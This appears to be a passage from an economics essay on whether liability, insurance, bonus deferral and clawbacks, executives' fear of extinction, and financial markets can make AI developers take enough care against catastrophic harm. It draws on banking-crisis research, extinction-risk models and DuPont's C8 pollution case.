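In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout tests whether the companies that build the most advanced AI models are judgment-proof by checking whether each could pay $20 billion in damages, about as much as insurers could cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but says it did not fund the research.

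Trout finds it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, since each had revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups were much weaker in mid-2025, when Trout collected the figures. Investors valued the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, and neither made a profit. A sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly have bankrupted most of the start-ups, though Trout thinks Anthropic might have raised the money if its investors had stayed calm.

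OpenAI's ability to pay was harder to judge, because investors valued it at $300 billion but one report estimated that it lost $5 billion in 2024. Trout considers Elon Musk's company xAI much better able to pay, partly because of Musk's personal fortune of about $374 billion. That money would help only if Musk chose to contribute it, since limited liability generally protects a shareholder's other wealth.

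Trout had previously described judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that it is not. For a $20 billion bill, the case for that conclusion is now stronger, because Anthropic's valuation has risen about 25-fold since mid-2025 and its cash alone would now cover the bill about 12 times.

But the $20 billion that insurers can pay is one five-hundredth of the $10 trillion harm. Trout puts the market values of the four large companies in the low trillions of dollars, so a $10 trillion harm would be more than the shareholders of any one of them could lose. Whether these companies are judgment-proof depends mostly on the size of the disaster.

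Trout also objects to the model's assumption that a company cares only about the money it has now. This leaves out future profits, the privileges a company loses in bankruptcy, and everything people value besides money. Trout doubts that Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident.

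The point about future profits is weaker here because we measure wealth by market value, which already includes the profits investors expect. Founders also have motives other than money, which the calculation leaves out. The thought experiment is persuasive about cash reserves, but it doesn't show how founders would act if they expected to pay for all of a $10 trillion disaster.

Trout blames most of the industry's neglect of safety on other pressures. Developers are racing for customers, safety research helps competitors who did not pay for it, and founders tend to be overconfident. These pressures would make a company spend less on care than Shavell's model predicts, because its injurer knows the odds and has no competitors. If Trout is right, a real company with the same wealth would spend less than $2.7 billion.

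## How far can deferred pay and clawbacks reach?

Managers, rather than shareholders, usually decide whether an AI model is ready for release, and a company can arrange managers' pay so that a bad decision costs them money years later. Banks have the most experience with this, because regulators partly blamed bonuses for the reckless lending and trading behind the 2008 financial crisis.

### How a bank takes back a bonus

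Suppose a British bank awards a manager a £1 million bonus for her work in 2026. If it pays her everything in early 2027, she keeps the money even if her decisions cause a heavy loss in 2028. The bank could instead defer part of the bonus and pay it in instalments over several years. An instalment vests when it becomes hers.

Before an instalment vests, the bank can cancel it by not paying. After that, the bank needs a clawback and has to recover the money from someone who may have spent it. Cancellation is therefore much easier, but it works only if the bad decision becomes known during the deferral period.

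Until 2025 the best-paid senior managers at British banks had to wait up to seven years for their deferred bonuses, plus another six to 12 months to sell any shares included in them, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum wait to four years for everyone whose decisions could endanger a bank. Banks that follow the calendar year must apply the new rules to bonuses for 2026.

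A bank must now defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 percent of anything above that. For the £1 million bonus this comes to £468,000, or £117,000 a year if the bank pays it in four equal instalments.

The regulators found that less than half of bad decisions had come to light within three years, and about 70 percent within four. After three years, the bank would have only one instalment of £117,000 left to cancel. So for more than half of bad decisions, it could cancel less than 12 percent of the manager's bonus for the year of the decision.

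The regulators answer that banks have other ways to recover the money. A bank must freeze instalments while it investigates a manager, and it can cancel bonuses from other years. If performance turns out to be very poor, a British bank can also claw back a bonus for seven to ten years after awarding it. The regulators accepted the shorter wait partly because most other countries have a similarly short one and British banks compete with foreign banks for staff.

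The British rules allow pay cuts for both misconduct and failures of risk management. A manager could therefore lose pay over a decision that mainly hurt the public, if the bank or its regulator judged that she had managed the risk badly.

### The American rule on accounting errors

Companies on American stock exchanges must also have a clawback policy, whatever their industry. The policy, required by SEC Rule 10D-1, applies when a company has to correct its published accounts, not when it harms the public. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq put the rule into effect in October 2023, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation*.

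Suppose an executive receives 1 percent of profits as a bonus. The company reports a profit of $500 million and pays her $5 million, then discovers that the true profit was $300 million. The company must recover the extra $2 million, even if she had nothing to do with the mistake. Mayer Brown's *Compensation Clawback Listing Standards Requirement* (2022) explains that the company recovers only the pay it awarded in error.

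If the same executive released an AI model that killed thousands of people, and the company had reported its profits correctly, the rule would not require her to return any of her pay. A company could voluntarily adopt a broader policy, but its shareholders would have little reason to want one that covered harm they did not expect to pay for.

### Why a longer wait can backfire

Managers who wait longer for their bonuses may not take fewer risks, as Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) explain in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. Shareholders decide how to pay managers, so if a regulator delays bonuses, shareholders can change the size of the bonus, the salary or how much care they want managers to take.

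In their model, a bank manager decides once how much effort to put into managing risk. More effort makes the bank less likely to fail in every later year. Shareholders cannot see the effort, so they promise a bonus that is paid on a set date if the bank has survived. By waiting longer, they learn more about how careful the manager was. But the manager is less patient than they are, so a later bonus is more expensive for them.

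The shareholders also want too little effort from the manager. They expect the government to rescue the bank's lenders, which lets them borrow cheaply for risky projects. The manager is doing what they want, and the regulator steps in because that is bad for everyone else.

Suppose the regulator requires a minimum wait of T years. If W(a) is the lowest cost of getting effort a without the rule, and W(a|T) is the lowest cost with it, the rule adds

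ΔW(a|T) = W(a|T) − W(a)

This works like a tax on shareholders. They will ask for more effort only if the tax falls more heavily on low effort than on high effort.

A moderate minimum wait reliably has this effect when the manager has good job offers elsewhere. Those offers fix how much her pay package must be worth, so shareholders who want more effort have to pay her later instead of paying her more. Careful managers' contracts therefore already have long waits, so the rule makes only careless managers' contracts more expensive.

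Without good outside offers, the result depends on how quickly a bank's survival reveals the manager's effort. In the simplest case, a bank's chance of failing is the same every year. The model's formulas then make the cost of getting any given effort proportional to

e^(gT) / T

where g is the gap between the manager's yearly discount rate and the shareholders'. If g is 20 percentage points, the cheapest wait is five years. A compulsory wait of seven years raises the cost by 7 percent, a wait of ten years raises it by 36 percent, and a wait of 20 years makes it five times as high. These percentages are the same for careful and careless managers, but careful managers need larger bonuses, so the rule adds more dollars to the cost of employing them. Shareholders respond by settling for less care.

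A long enough minimum wait backfires in every version of the model, even when the manager has good offers. Compulsory clawbacks do not help, because shareholders already make the deferred bonus depend on the bank's survival. Shareholders can also move pay from bonuses into salary, which the clawback does not touch. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Colonnello and others that found that banks made this switch. British regulators hope their shorter waiting period will encourage banks to move some pay back into bonuses.

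AI companies may fit the favorable case because rivals compete hard for their senior staff, so a moderate minimum deferral period might make managers more careful than shareholders would like. But in the model, deferral alone achieves the best available result only when shareholders already want nearly the right amount of care. An AI company's shareholders could lose at most 15 percent of a $10 trillion harm, so they probably want far less. For banks, Hoffmann and colleagues would first make shareholders put in more of their own money, and would use moderate deferral only if regulators cannot raise that requirement far enough.

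### Bank chiefs who lost fortunes

Many bank chiefs had a lot to lose in 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010) and found that the median chief held shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay. They calculated how many dollars each chief would have gained from a 1 percent rise in the bank's share price at the end of 2006. They compared those figures with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for size, earlier returns and share price relative to book value.

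Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between banks, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' money in the bank) 10.5 points lower.

The chief executives do not seem to have expected the crisis. More than three quarters reported no share sales, and the researchers found no trades that would have protected them against a fall in the share price. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares, and the median loss was about $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with large stakes took risks that looked profitable for shareholders but turned out badly.

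A correlation across 95 banks cannot prove that large stakes caused the losses, and the researchers found no clear link with share returns when they measured the stake as the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned. But the banks whose chief executives had the most money at risk did not do better than the others, as they should have if a large stake were enough to make a bank safe.

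### Bear Stearns and Lehman

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) object in *The Wages of Failure* that counting only the losses during the crisis leaves out the money executives had already taken home. They used official filings to trace the pay of the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Each bank's chief executive lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price, but both top-five teams made money over the whole period from 2000 to 2008.

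The table gives their estimates in January 2009 dollars. The last row subtracts the bonuses from the net gain.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings in 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Cash from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
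| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |
| Net gain if they had returned every bonus | $337 million | $249 million |

Neither bank clawed back any bonuses. Even if both had recovered them all, the executives would still have come out well ahead, because most of their money came from selling shares. Shareholders who kept their shares throughout lost most of their investment.

The executives sold these shares even though both banks made them hold share awards for five years. Long-serving executives could sell an old batch each year as they received a new one. Lehman also granted options that executives could often exercise within a year.

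In *Compensation Structure and Systemic Risk*, his 2009 testimony to Congress, Bebchuk proposed making executives wait a fixed number of years after their shares vest before selling them. He opposed making them wait until retirement because the executives with the most valuable shares would then have the strongest reason to leave.

Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that pay might have encouraged excessive risk, but do not claim to prove that it did. They accept that the executives kept too many shares to have expected the collapse. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treat this study and Fahlenbrach and Stulz's as rival explanations of the crisis, the first based on bad incentives and the second on risks that nobody foresaw.

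The disagreement matters less for the public than it seems, because shareholders can gain from risks that leave other people with the losses. If Fahlenbrach and Stulz are right, managers took ruinous risks even though they shared their shareholders' losses. If Bebchuk and colleagues are right, executives sold their shares too early, and making them wait longer would have brought their interests closer to those of long-term shareholders, but not necessarily to the public's.

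### Paying managers in bonds

In *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), Bebchuk and Spamann separate this second problem from short-termism. They argue that tying pay more closely to shareholders' interests can prevent risks that are bad for shareholders, but not risks that shareholders like but the public should not accept.

Bebchuk's testimony includes an example of a bank with $100 of assets. In simplified form, depositors provide $90, bondholders provide $6 and shareholders provide $4. If the bank loses money, the shareholders lose first, then the bondholders, and then the depositors or the government that guarantees their deposits. A manager who holds shares loses nothing more on them once the bank has lost $4, no matter how many years she must keep them.

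Bebchuk and Spamann would tie a bank executive's pay to a fixed percentage of the bank's shares and bonds together. Suppose she can make one of two bets, each equally likely to win or lose, and any winnings go to the shareholders. The table shows the average result for each group.

| Average result for | Bet 1: win $8 or lose $12 | Bet 2: win $11 or lose $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$2.00 | +$3.50 |
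| Shareholders and bondholders | −$1.00 | +$0.50 |
| Everyone, including depositors or the government | −$2.00 | −$9.50 |

A manager who holds only shares would make both bets. A manager whose pay also depends on the bonds would refuse the first but still make the second, which is much worse for everyone else. Her loss stops at $10, and the remaining $20 falls on depositors or the government.

*Fixing Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk, 2009) suggests going further by subtracting any government rescue payments from the value that determines the manager's pay. After the $30 loss, however, the bank's shares and bonds would be worthless, and subtracting the $20 rescue payment would make the total negative. A company can cut a manager's pay to zero, but going below zero would require her to hand over her own money.

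He also suggests reducing pay before anything goes wrong. The price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, shows how likely investors think a default is. If they put the chance of this bank's default at 5 percent, his formula would subtract 5 percent of the $90 in deposits, or $4.50, from the $10 that determines the manager's pay. She would then lose money as soon as investors became worried. For an AI company, these contracts would reflect only the chance that it fails to repay its lenders, not the harm it might do to anyone else.

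Other economists have proposed paying managers partly in debt. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Edmans and Liu that recommends combining shares with something like an uninsured company pension. A manager owed such a pension is a creditor of the company and can lose the pension if the company fails.

Paying managers partly in debt would only modestly widen the loss that their pay reflects at an AI company. Suppose a manager's pay depended on Anthropic's entire $1.5 trillion value and on its roughly $900 billion of infrastructure commitments, counted entirely as debt. The total would be $2.4 trillion, or 24 percent of a $10 trillion harm. This overstates the debt, because many of the commitments are payments for services that suppliers have yet to provide.

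### Is personal ruin enough?

A manager does not have to pay for a whole catastrophe in order to fear it. Someone who would lose her savings, her house and her career might be very careful even if all of that came to a millionth of the harm. But whether she is careful enough also depends on how likely the disaster is and what she gains by taking the risk. A manager who cares only about money goes ahead when

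G > q × L

where G is what she gains by hurrying, q is the extra chance of disaster that hurrying causes, and L is what she expects to lose if the disaster happens. The size of the harm to other people does not appear in this formula.

Suppose an executive has a fortune of $100 million and would lose all of it in a disaster. If hurrying adds a 10 percent chance of disaster, her expected loss is $10 million, and a $5 million bonus for hurrying would not tempt her. If it adds a 1 percent chance, her expected loss is $1 million, and she takes the bonus.

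Most people fear ruin more than this calculation assumes. Suppose each halving of her wealth hurts her equally, and the disaster would leave her with $1 million. She would then want about $4.8 million to accept the 1 percent risk, almost five times as much as she would want without this added fear. The $5 million bonus would still be just enough.

A small personal loss can deter a manager if her share of the gain is equally small. In the earlier example, releasing a model early added $50 billion to expected profit and created a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Ignoring the delay, a manager with 0.1 percent of the shares would gain $50 million, so she would refuse only if the disaster would cost her more than $5 billion. Her shares are worth $1.5 billion, so her expected loss is $15 million and she would release the model. The owners would make the same choice, because her shares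 give her the same fraction of their gain and their loss.

Paying her less for speed would work better. If an early release earned her only $500,000, even a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million would deter her. But shareholders set her pay, and in this example they expect to gain $35 billion from the early release, net of their own losses. They could afford a bonus large enough to change her mind. A regulator who wanted the threat of ruin to deter executives would therefore have to limit the rewards for haste as well as increase the penalties for disaster.

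The threat also works only if the manager believes the disaster could happen. Someone with $900 million in shares has good reason to sell if there is even a 5 percent chance of losing everything, because the expected loss is $45 million. The chiefs of Bear Stearns and Lehman sold some stock every year but still held millions of shares when their banks collapsed, so they probably thought the danger was much smaller. An AI executive equally confident that a model is safe would have little reason to delay its release, however much of her fortune a disaster would destroy.

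## What if the disaster would kill the owners too?

If a disaster killed everyone, an AI executive would lose her fortune and her life, and her children and all the company's shareholders would die too. One might object that these people already have the strongest possible reason to be careful, whatever the law would make them pay.

The objection works only for extinction or something close to it. A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors, and the executive would probably be one of them. If a disaster killed a million people at random out of 8.2 billion, her chance of dying would be about 1 in 8,200.

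### What selfish people would pay to survive

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) works out how much people who cared only about themselves would spend to avoid extinction. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 of annual economic output per American. Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

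In Jones's model, people live through one dangerous period, normally ten years, and extinction may come at the end of it. They choose what share of their income, s, to spend on making extinction less likely. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1 percent more, δ is the chance of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

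Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

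The percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. Paying 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If people must pay every year for ten years, the 1.8 percent falls to about 0.18 percent.

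Selfish people would still have good reason to pay for effective safety measures. Spending 1 percent of output on them for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. That is worth paying if it lowers the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly a twelfth of a 1 percent risk.

### One life out of eight billion

The selfish people in Jones's model all pay together, because the risk depends on their combined spending. Suppose that spending 1 percent of output for ten years would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each of about 340 million Americans would pay $8,500 and gain $10,000 worth of safety. An American who paid $8,500 alone would gain about 0.003 cents' worth. She might vote for a tax that made everyone pay, but she would not pay voluntarily on her own.

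Countries face the same temptation to let others pay. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh calls the survival of the species a global public good. Any country that pays to protect it also protects all the others.

An AI executive is in a different position because she decides how a company spends billions of dollars. If she owns 0.1 percent of the shares, she bears only a thousandth of the cost of safety but gets the whole benefit of staying alive. She would therefore be willing to spend up to a thousand times as much of the company's money to protect her life as she would spend of her own.

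The earlier formula for care shows how much difference this makes. It starts with a 1 percent chance of disaster and owners who can lose $1.5 trillion.

| What the executive counts | Spending on care | Remaining chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Money only | $2.7 billion | 1 in 1,500 |
| Money and a family of five, at $10 million each | $2.7 billion | 1 in 1,550 |
| Money and a family of five, at $1 billion each | $4.2 billion | 1 in 6,500 |
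| Everyone alive, at $10 million each | $13.6 billion | 1 in 82 million |

An executive who puts a very high value on her family would make the company much safer than its shareholders want. A founder with voting control could act on that preference, but shareholders might overrule a hired manager who did. Even the executive in the table who values her family most would leave a risk more than 12,000 times as high as the public would want, because she counts five people rather than 8.2 billion.

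Her fear also deters her much less as the risk gets smaller. In the earlier example of an early release, she gained $50 million and faced an expected loss of $15 million on her shares. She would be accepting a 1 percent chance of her family's death for a net $35 million, and many people who already had $1.5 billion would refuse. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000, she would refuse only if she valued her family's lives at nearly $500 billion. Yet that risk means 820,000 deaths on average.

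Some executives may even think that building AI is the best way to stay alive. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. Suppose a 60-year-old expects to live another 25 years and believes that AI would add 25 more if it goes well. If she wants only to maximize her expected years of life, she would accept any risk of extinction below 50 percent. With the same goal, a ten-year-old with 70 years left, offered the same extra 25, would accept a risk of up to about 26 percent.

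### How much can one company change?

The executive's caution protects her only from her own company. Suppose hers is one of five companies, each building a system with an independent 2 percent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is about 9.6 percent. If her company stops and the other four continue, the risk is still about 7.8 percent.

Stopping would still improve her chances of survival by 1.8 percentage points, which is a large gain for anyone who wants to live. But the gain shrinks if her customers and staff move to a rival that then builds faster. It disappears if the danger lies in the technology itself and a rival would release an equally dangerous system a few months later. This is why the damage cancelled out in the earlier model of two developers racing to deploy AGI. She might also think staying in the race is safer if she believes her company is the most careful of the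 five.

Competition can also make a company less cautious. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) that a firm may want people to keep control of its important decisions but have to hand that control to AI because rivals that do so are more efficient. Each firm's choice makes sense on its own, but together the firms give up control they might all have preferred to keep.

An executive who fears death has a much better reason to support a rule that binds every company than to restrain only her own. Such a rule could remove most of the 9.6 percent, while her own restraint removes less than a fifth of it. Jones similarly writes that the AI labs' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

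### Do the builders think they are in danger?

Self-preservation motivates only people who believe the danger is real, and experts disagree widely about its size. Leigh describes a survey in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 41 and 51 percent of the researchers put the chance above 10 percent.

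The people who build the most powerful systems are probably not a random sample of those who could. Suppose five equally capable teams estimate the risk of a project at 0.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10 percent, and each would go ahead only if the risk were below 1 percent. Only the first team builds the system. If the true risk is near the middle of the estimates, that team has underestimated the danger most. Its members may want to live and still take a risk they would have refused had they estimated it correctly.

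Some people inside the AI companies do think the risk is large. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 after warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives," which fits the idea that the most worried people leave. But a colleague put the odds of extinction from AI above 10 percent. Jones also names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the experts who have warned of potentially catastrophic outcomes. For executives like these, the belief that others will build the technology anyway may matter more than any belief that it is safe.

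### Why danger makes people impatient

Fear of extinction can also shorten people's horizons. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, start from the familiar idea that people discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. If m is a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M is the yearly chance of human extinction, a purely selfish person has a discount factor of

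(1 − M) × (1 − m)

Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself does not need to discount for her own death, because her children can enjoy what she leaves behind. In a population of constant size, her discount factor is simply

1 − M

Having children does not protect an owner against extinction, because extinction would kill them too. If there is no risk of extinction, she values $100 for her family in 30 years at the full $100. If the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent, she values it at about $74, and at 5 percent, about $21.

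Fear of extinction can make a patient shareholder look impatient, as the chance that a liability would lapse did in the earlier example. Tax breaks for long-term shareholders would not change that, because the investor is reasonably allowing for the chance that nobody will be alive to collect the returns.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger, the less reason people have to invest in preventing it. There is a little evidence that people behave this way. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) cites a study that found a rise in births in American states nearer to Cuba nine months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The researchers thought people were worrying less about the future, although the increase in Florida was less than 0.2 children per thousand women.

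In Jones's model, by contrast, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent raises the recommended safety spending from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of output. Those levels are too high, but it makes sense for spending to rise with the danger, because there is more risk to remove. The two results differ because Jones lets people reduce the risk, while Growiec and Prettner hold it fixed and calculate only how it affects patience. They accept that their paradox would not apply if people believed a particular measure would work.

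The paradox is therefore strongest for safety work whose benefits come late. A research program that would take 20 years to produce a safeguard helps only if humanity survives that long. The chance of that is about 82 percent at a yearly risk of 1 percent and about 36 percent at 5 percent. A safeguard that works next year loses hardly any value.

### Why share prices do not show the risk of extinction

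In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson explains that markets would not price in extinction because it would destroy every asset and every investor, so no investment would pay out afterward. Even investors who feared extinction might therefore not sell shares in the companies that could cause it.

Suppose an AI company's share and a government bond will each pay $100 next year if humanity survives. A 10 percent chance of extinction makes both 10 percent less likely to pay, so an investor has no reason to swap the share for the bond. Betting against the company does not work either. An investor who sells borrowed shares hopes to buy them back later at a lower price, but after an extinction she could not buy them back or spend the profit.

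*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reaches the same result in a formal model. The ratio of a risky asset's price to a safe asset's price depends only on what happens in the futures where people survive. So if investors expected the same profits from two companies in those futures, the companies would have the same share price, even if one would certainly never harm anyone and the other had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

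Hanson suggests looking for the risk indirectly. If extinction were at all likely, disasters that destroyed most but not all of the world's wealth should be likely too, and investors who expected to survive would care about those. Hanson used a formula that Pindyck and Wang had fitted to American financial and economic data from 1947 to 2008. It gave a chance of only 1.6 in 100,000 that, within two centuries, a single shock would destroy more than half of all capital. A more pessimistic estimate from other economists raised that chance to 85 percent, but the chance of losing 95 percent or more was still only one in a million.

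This is weak evidence about AI. The formula assumes that huge disasters follow the same pattern as small ones, as Hanson admits, and the data end long before the current AI boom. A powerful AI system might also do little damage until it escaped control and then kill everyone, without causing a mid-sized disaster first.

Markets moved surprisingly little during the Cuban crisis. Burdekin and Siklos quote an estimate that American shares fell about 7 percent and had mostly recovered by the time the Soviet leader backed down. But when they focus on the worst 1 percent of returns, they find that uncertainty about the crisis hurt share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Investors may have thought that war was unlikely, or they may have seen no point in selling, since their money would probably have been worthless too after a nuclear war.

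### Interest rates as a warning

Investors who expect to die soon can still do one useful thing with their money, which is to spend it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that extinction risk should therefore appear in interest rates. If people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract their money. In the simplest version of their model, the interest rate after inflation is

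r = ρ + g / σ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to ρ, and so to the interest rate.

In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either very powerful AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

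But no one could tell from a high interest rate whether investors expected a disaster or a boom. If people expected AI to make everyone rich, they would also save less, because they would have less need for the money later. Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and show that the two have identical effects on prices in their model.

They also found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when leading companies released AI models. In their model, that means investors came to expect slower growth, or a lower chance of doom or bliss, or both. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeats the test with models that anyone can download. Yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical such release, but the releases' combined effect was hard to distinguish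 from zero.

Even a perfectly clear signal would do little to make one AI company more careful. If investors feared extinction, interest rates would rise for everyone, including the most careful AI developer and a family buying a house, so the most reckless developer would pay no extra for having caused the fear.

### Buying AI shares for protection

Some investors may buy AI shares because AI frightens them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. AI agents wrote the paper, apart from a preface and most of an appendix. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them an outline and a set of tests, chose the best of several drafts and corrected a few errors. According to the preface, one of the three propositions, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written. The results on share prices do not depend on it.

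In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity," a sudden leap in what AI can do. If one happens, total consumption rises by half, but most of the gain goes to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares ordinary households cannot buy. An ordinary household's share of the total halves, so it consumes 25 percent less. Dividends from publicly traded AI companies roughly triple, so a household that fears losing its income to AI can protect itself by buying those companies' shares, which pay the most when the household is worst off.

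The model represents extinction as the fraction of singularities that kill everyone, after which shares pay nothing. The table gives share prices in three of the paper's cases, as multiples of a year's dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Singularities that kill everyone | Yearly chance of extinction | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% | 10.2 | 9.7 |
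| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 1% | None | None | 26.5 | 13.3 |

Extinction risk lowers the price of AI shares here, from 26.5 to 20.5, because it replaces some of the futures in which they would have paid off best. Their price also falls relative to other shares. But between the first row and the second, the yearly chance of extinction rises tenfold and the price of AI shares doubles. Investors who think a singularity is more likely want more protection from it, and this raises the price more than the added risk of extinction lowers it.

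These figures rest on assumptions chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so they cannot show how much of today's AI share prices comes from fear. They do show that AI shares can become more expensive as AI becomes more dangerous. AI companies' owners would also gain if singularities became less deadly, but owners of a careful company would gain no more than owners of a careless one, because share prices depend on the chance that anyone's AI kills everyone.

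### What investors say about extinction

In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (September 2026), the S&P analyst Naveen Sarma answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and added that the question does not really come up in meetings.

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on revenue. Singh thought the danger could even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. This resembles Chen's model, except that in Chen's model investors use the shares themselves as protection.

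Others expected the warnings to hurt investors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought a departing researcher's warning about extinction could sink Anthropic's share sale (Duprey, 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*). The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some people feared the White House might respond by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's. Both fears concern money investors would lose while still alive. Anthropic later sold shares to the public, although its prospectus warned of existential risk.

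A few interviews cannot represent every shareholder, but they fit the theory. A high share price shows that investors expect large profits if humanity survives and do not expect lawsuits or regulation to take most of those profits, but it does not show that they think extinction is unlikely.

Prices should respond much more to accidents that leave customers, courts and shareholders in place. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that he worried far more about security and operational failures than about the end of humanity. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Investors who sold their shares before the update avoided that loss and could spend the money they saved.

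## How have long-lived firms handled dangerous products?

Unlike the harm from CrowdStrike's faulty update, the harm that a chemical or oil company causes can go unnoticed for decades, and some of these companies last long enough to have to pay for it. Researchers have used these companies' records to test whether owners who look further ahead take more care, or whether owners take care only when they expect to pay.

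### DuPont's choice in 1984

DuPont, an American chemical company founded in 1802, had a reputation for planning ahead and treating its neighbors well. From 1951 it used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. C8 does not break down in nature and builds up in human blood. Shapira and Zingales chose to study DuPont partly because it seemed an unlikely polluter. Their paper, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), draws on thousands of internal documents that came out in lawsuits. They first published their analysis in 2017.

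By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the company monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two of the babies had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbors. In 1984 it sent employees to collect tap water near the plant, and the samples contained C8.

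Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it and install an incinerator to cut emissions, or keep using it without one. They understood that the company's doctors and lawyers wanted to stop. They chose to keep using C8 without an incinerator, and DuPont more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, discounting every amount to 1984.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
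|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from products that needed C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Building and running an incinerator | $19 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 neighbors | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements that DuPont paid up to 2017 | $100 million |

The profit explains why DuPont did not want to give up C8, but not why it refused the incinerator. The health estimate covers only six diseases that independent scientists later linked to C8, and it leaves out all environmental damage. If the incinerator had prevented even a tenth of the estimated harm, it would have been worth nearly twice its cost.

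DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion. The largest parts were settlements of about $457 million in 2005, including medical monitoring, and $670 million in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments at 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate on US Treasury bills in 1984, which reduces them to $100 million. An owner certain of having to pay would have bought the incinerator, but one who saw less than a 19 percent chance of it would not have.

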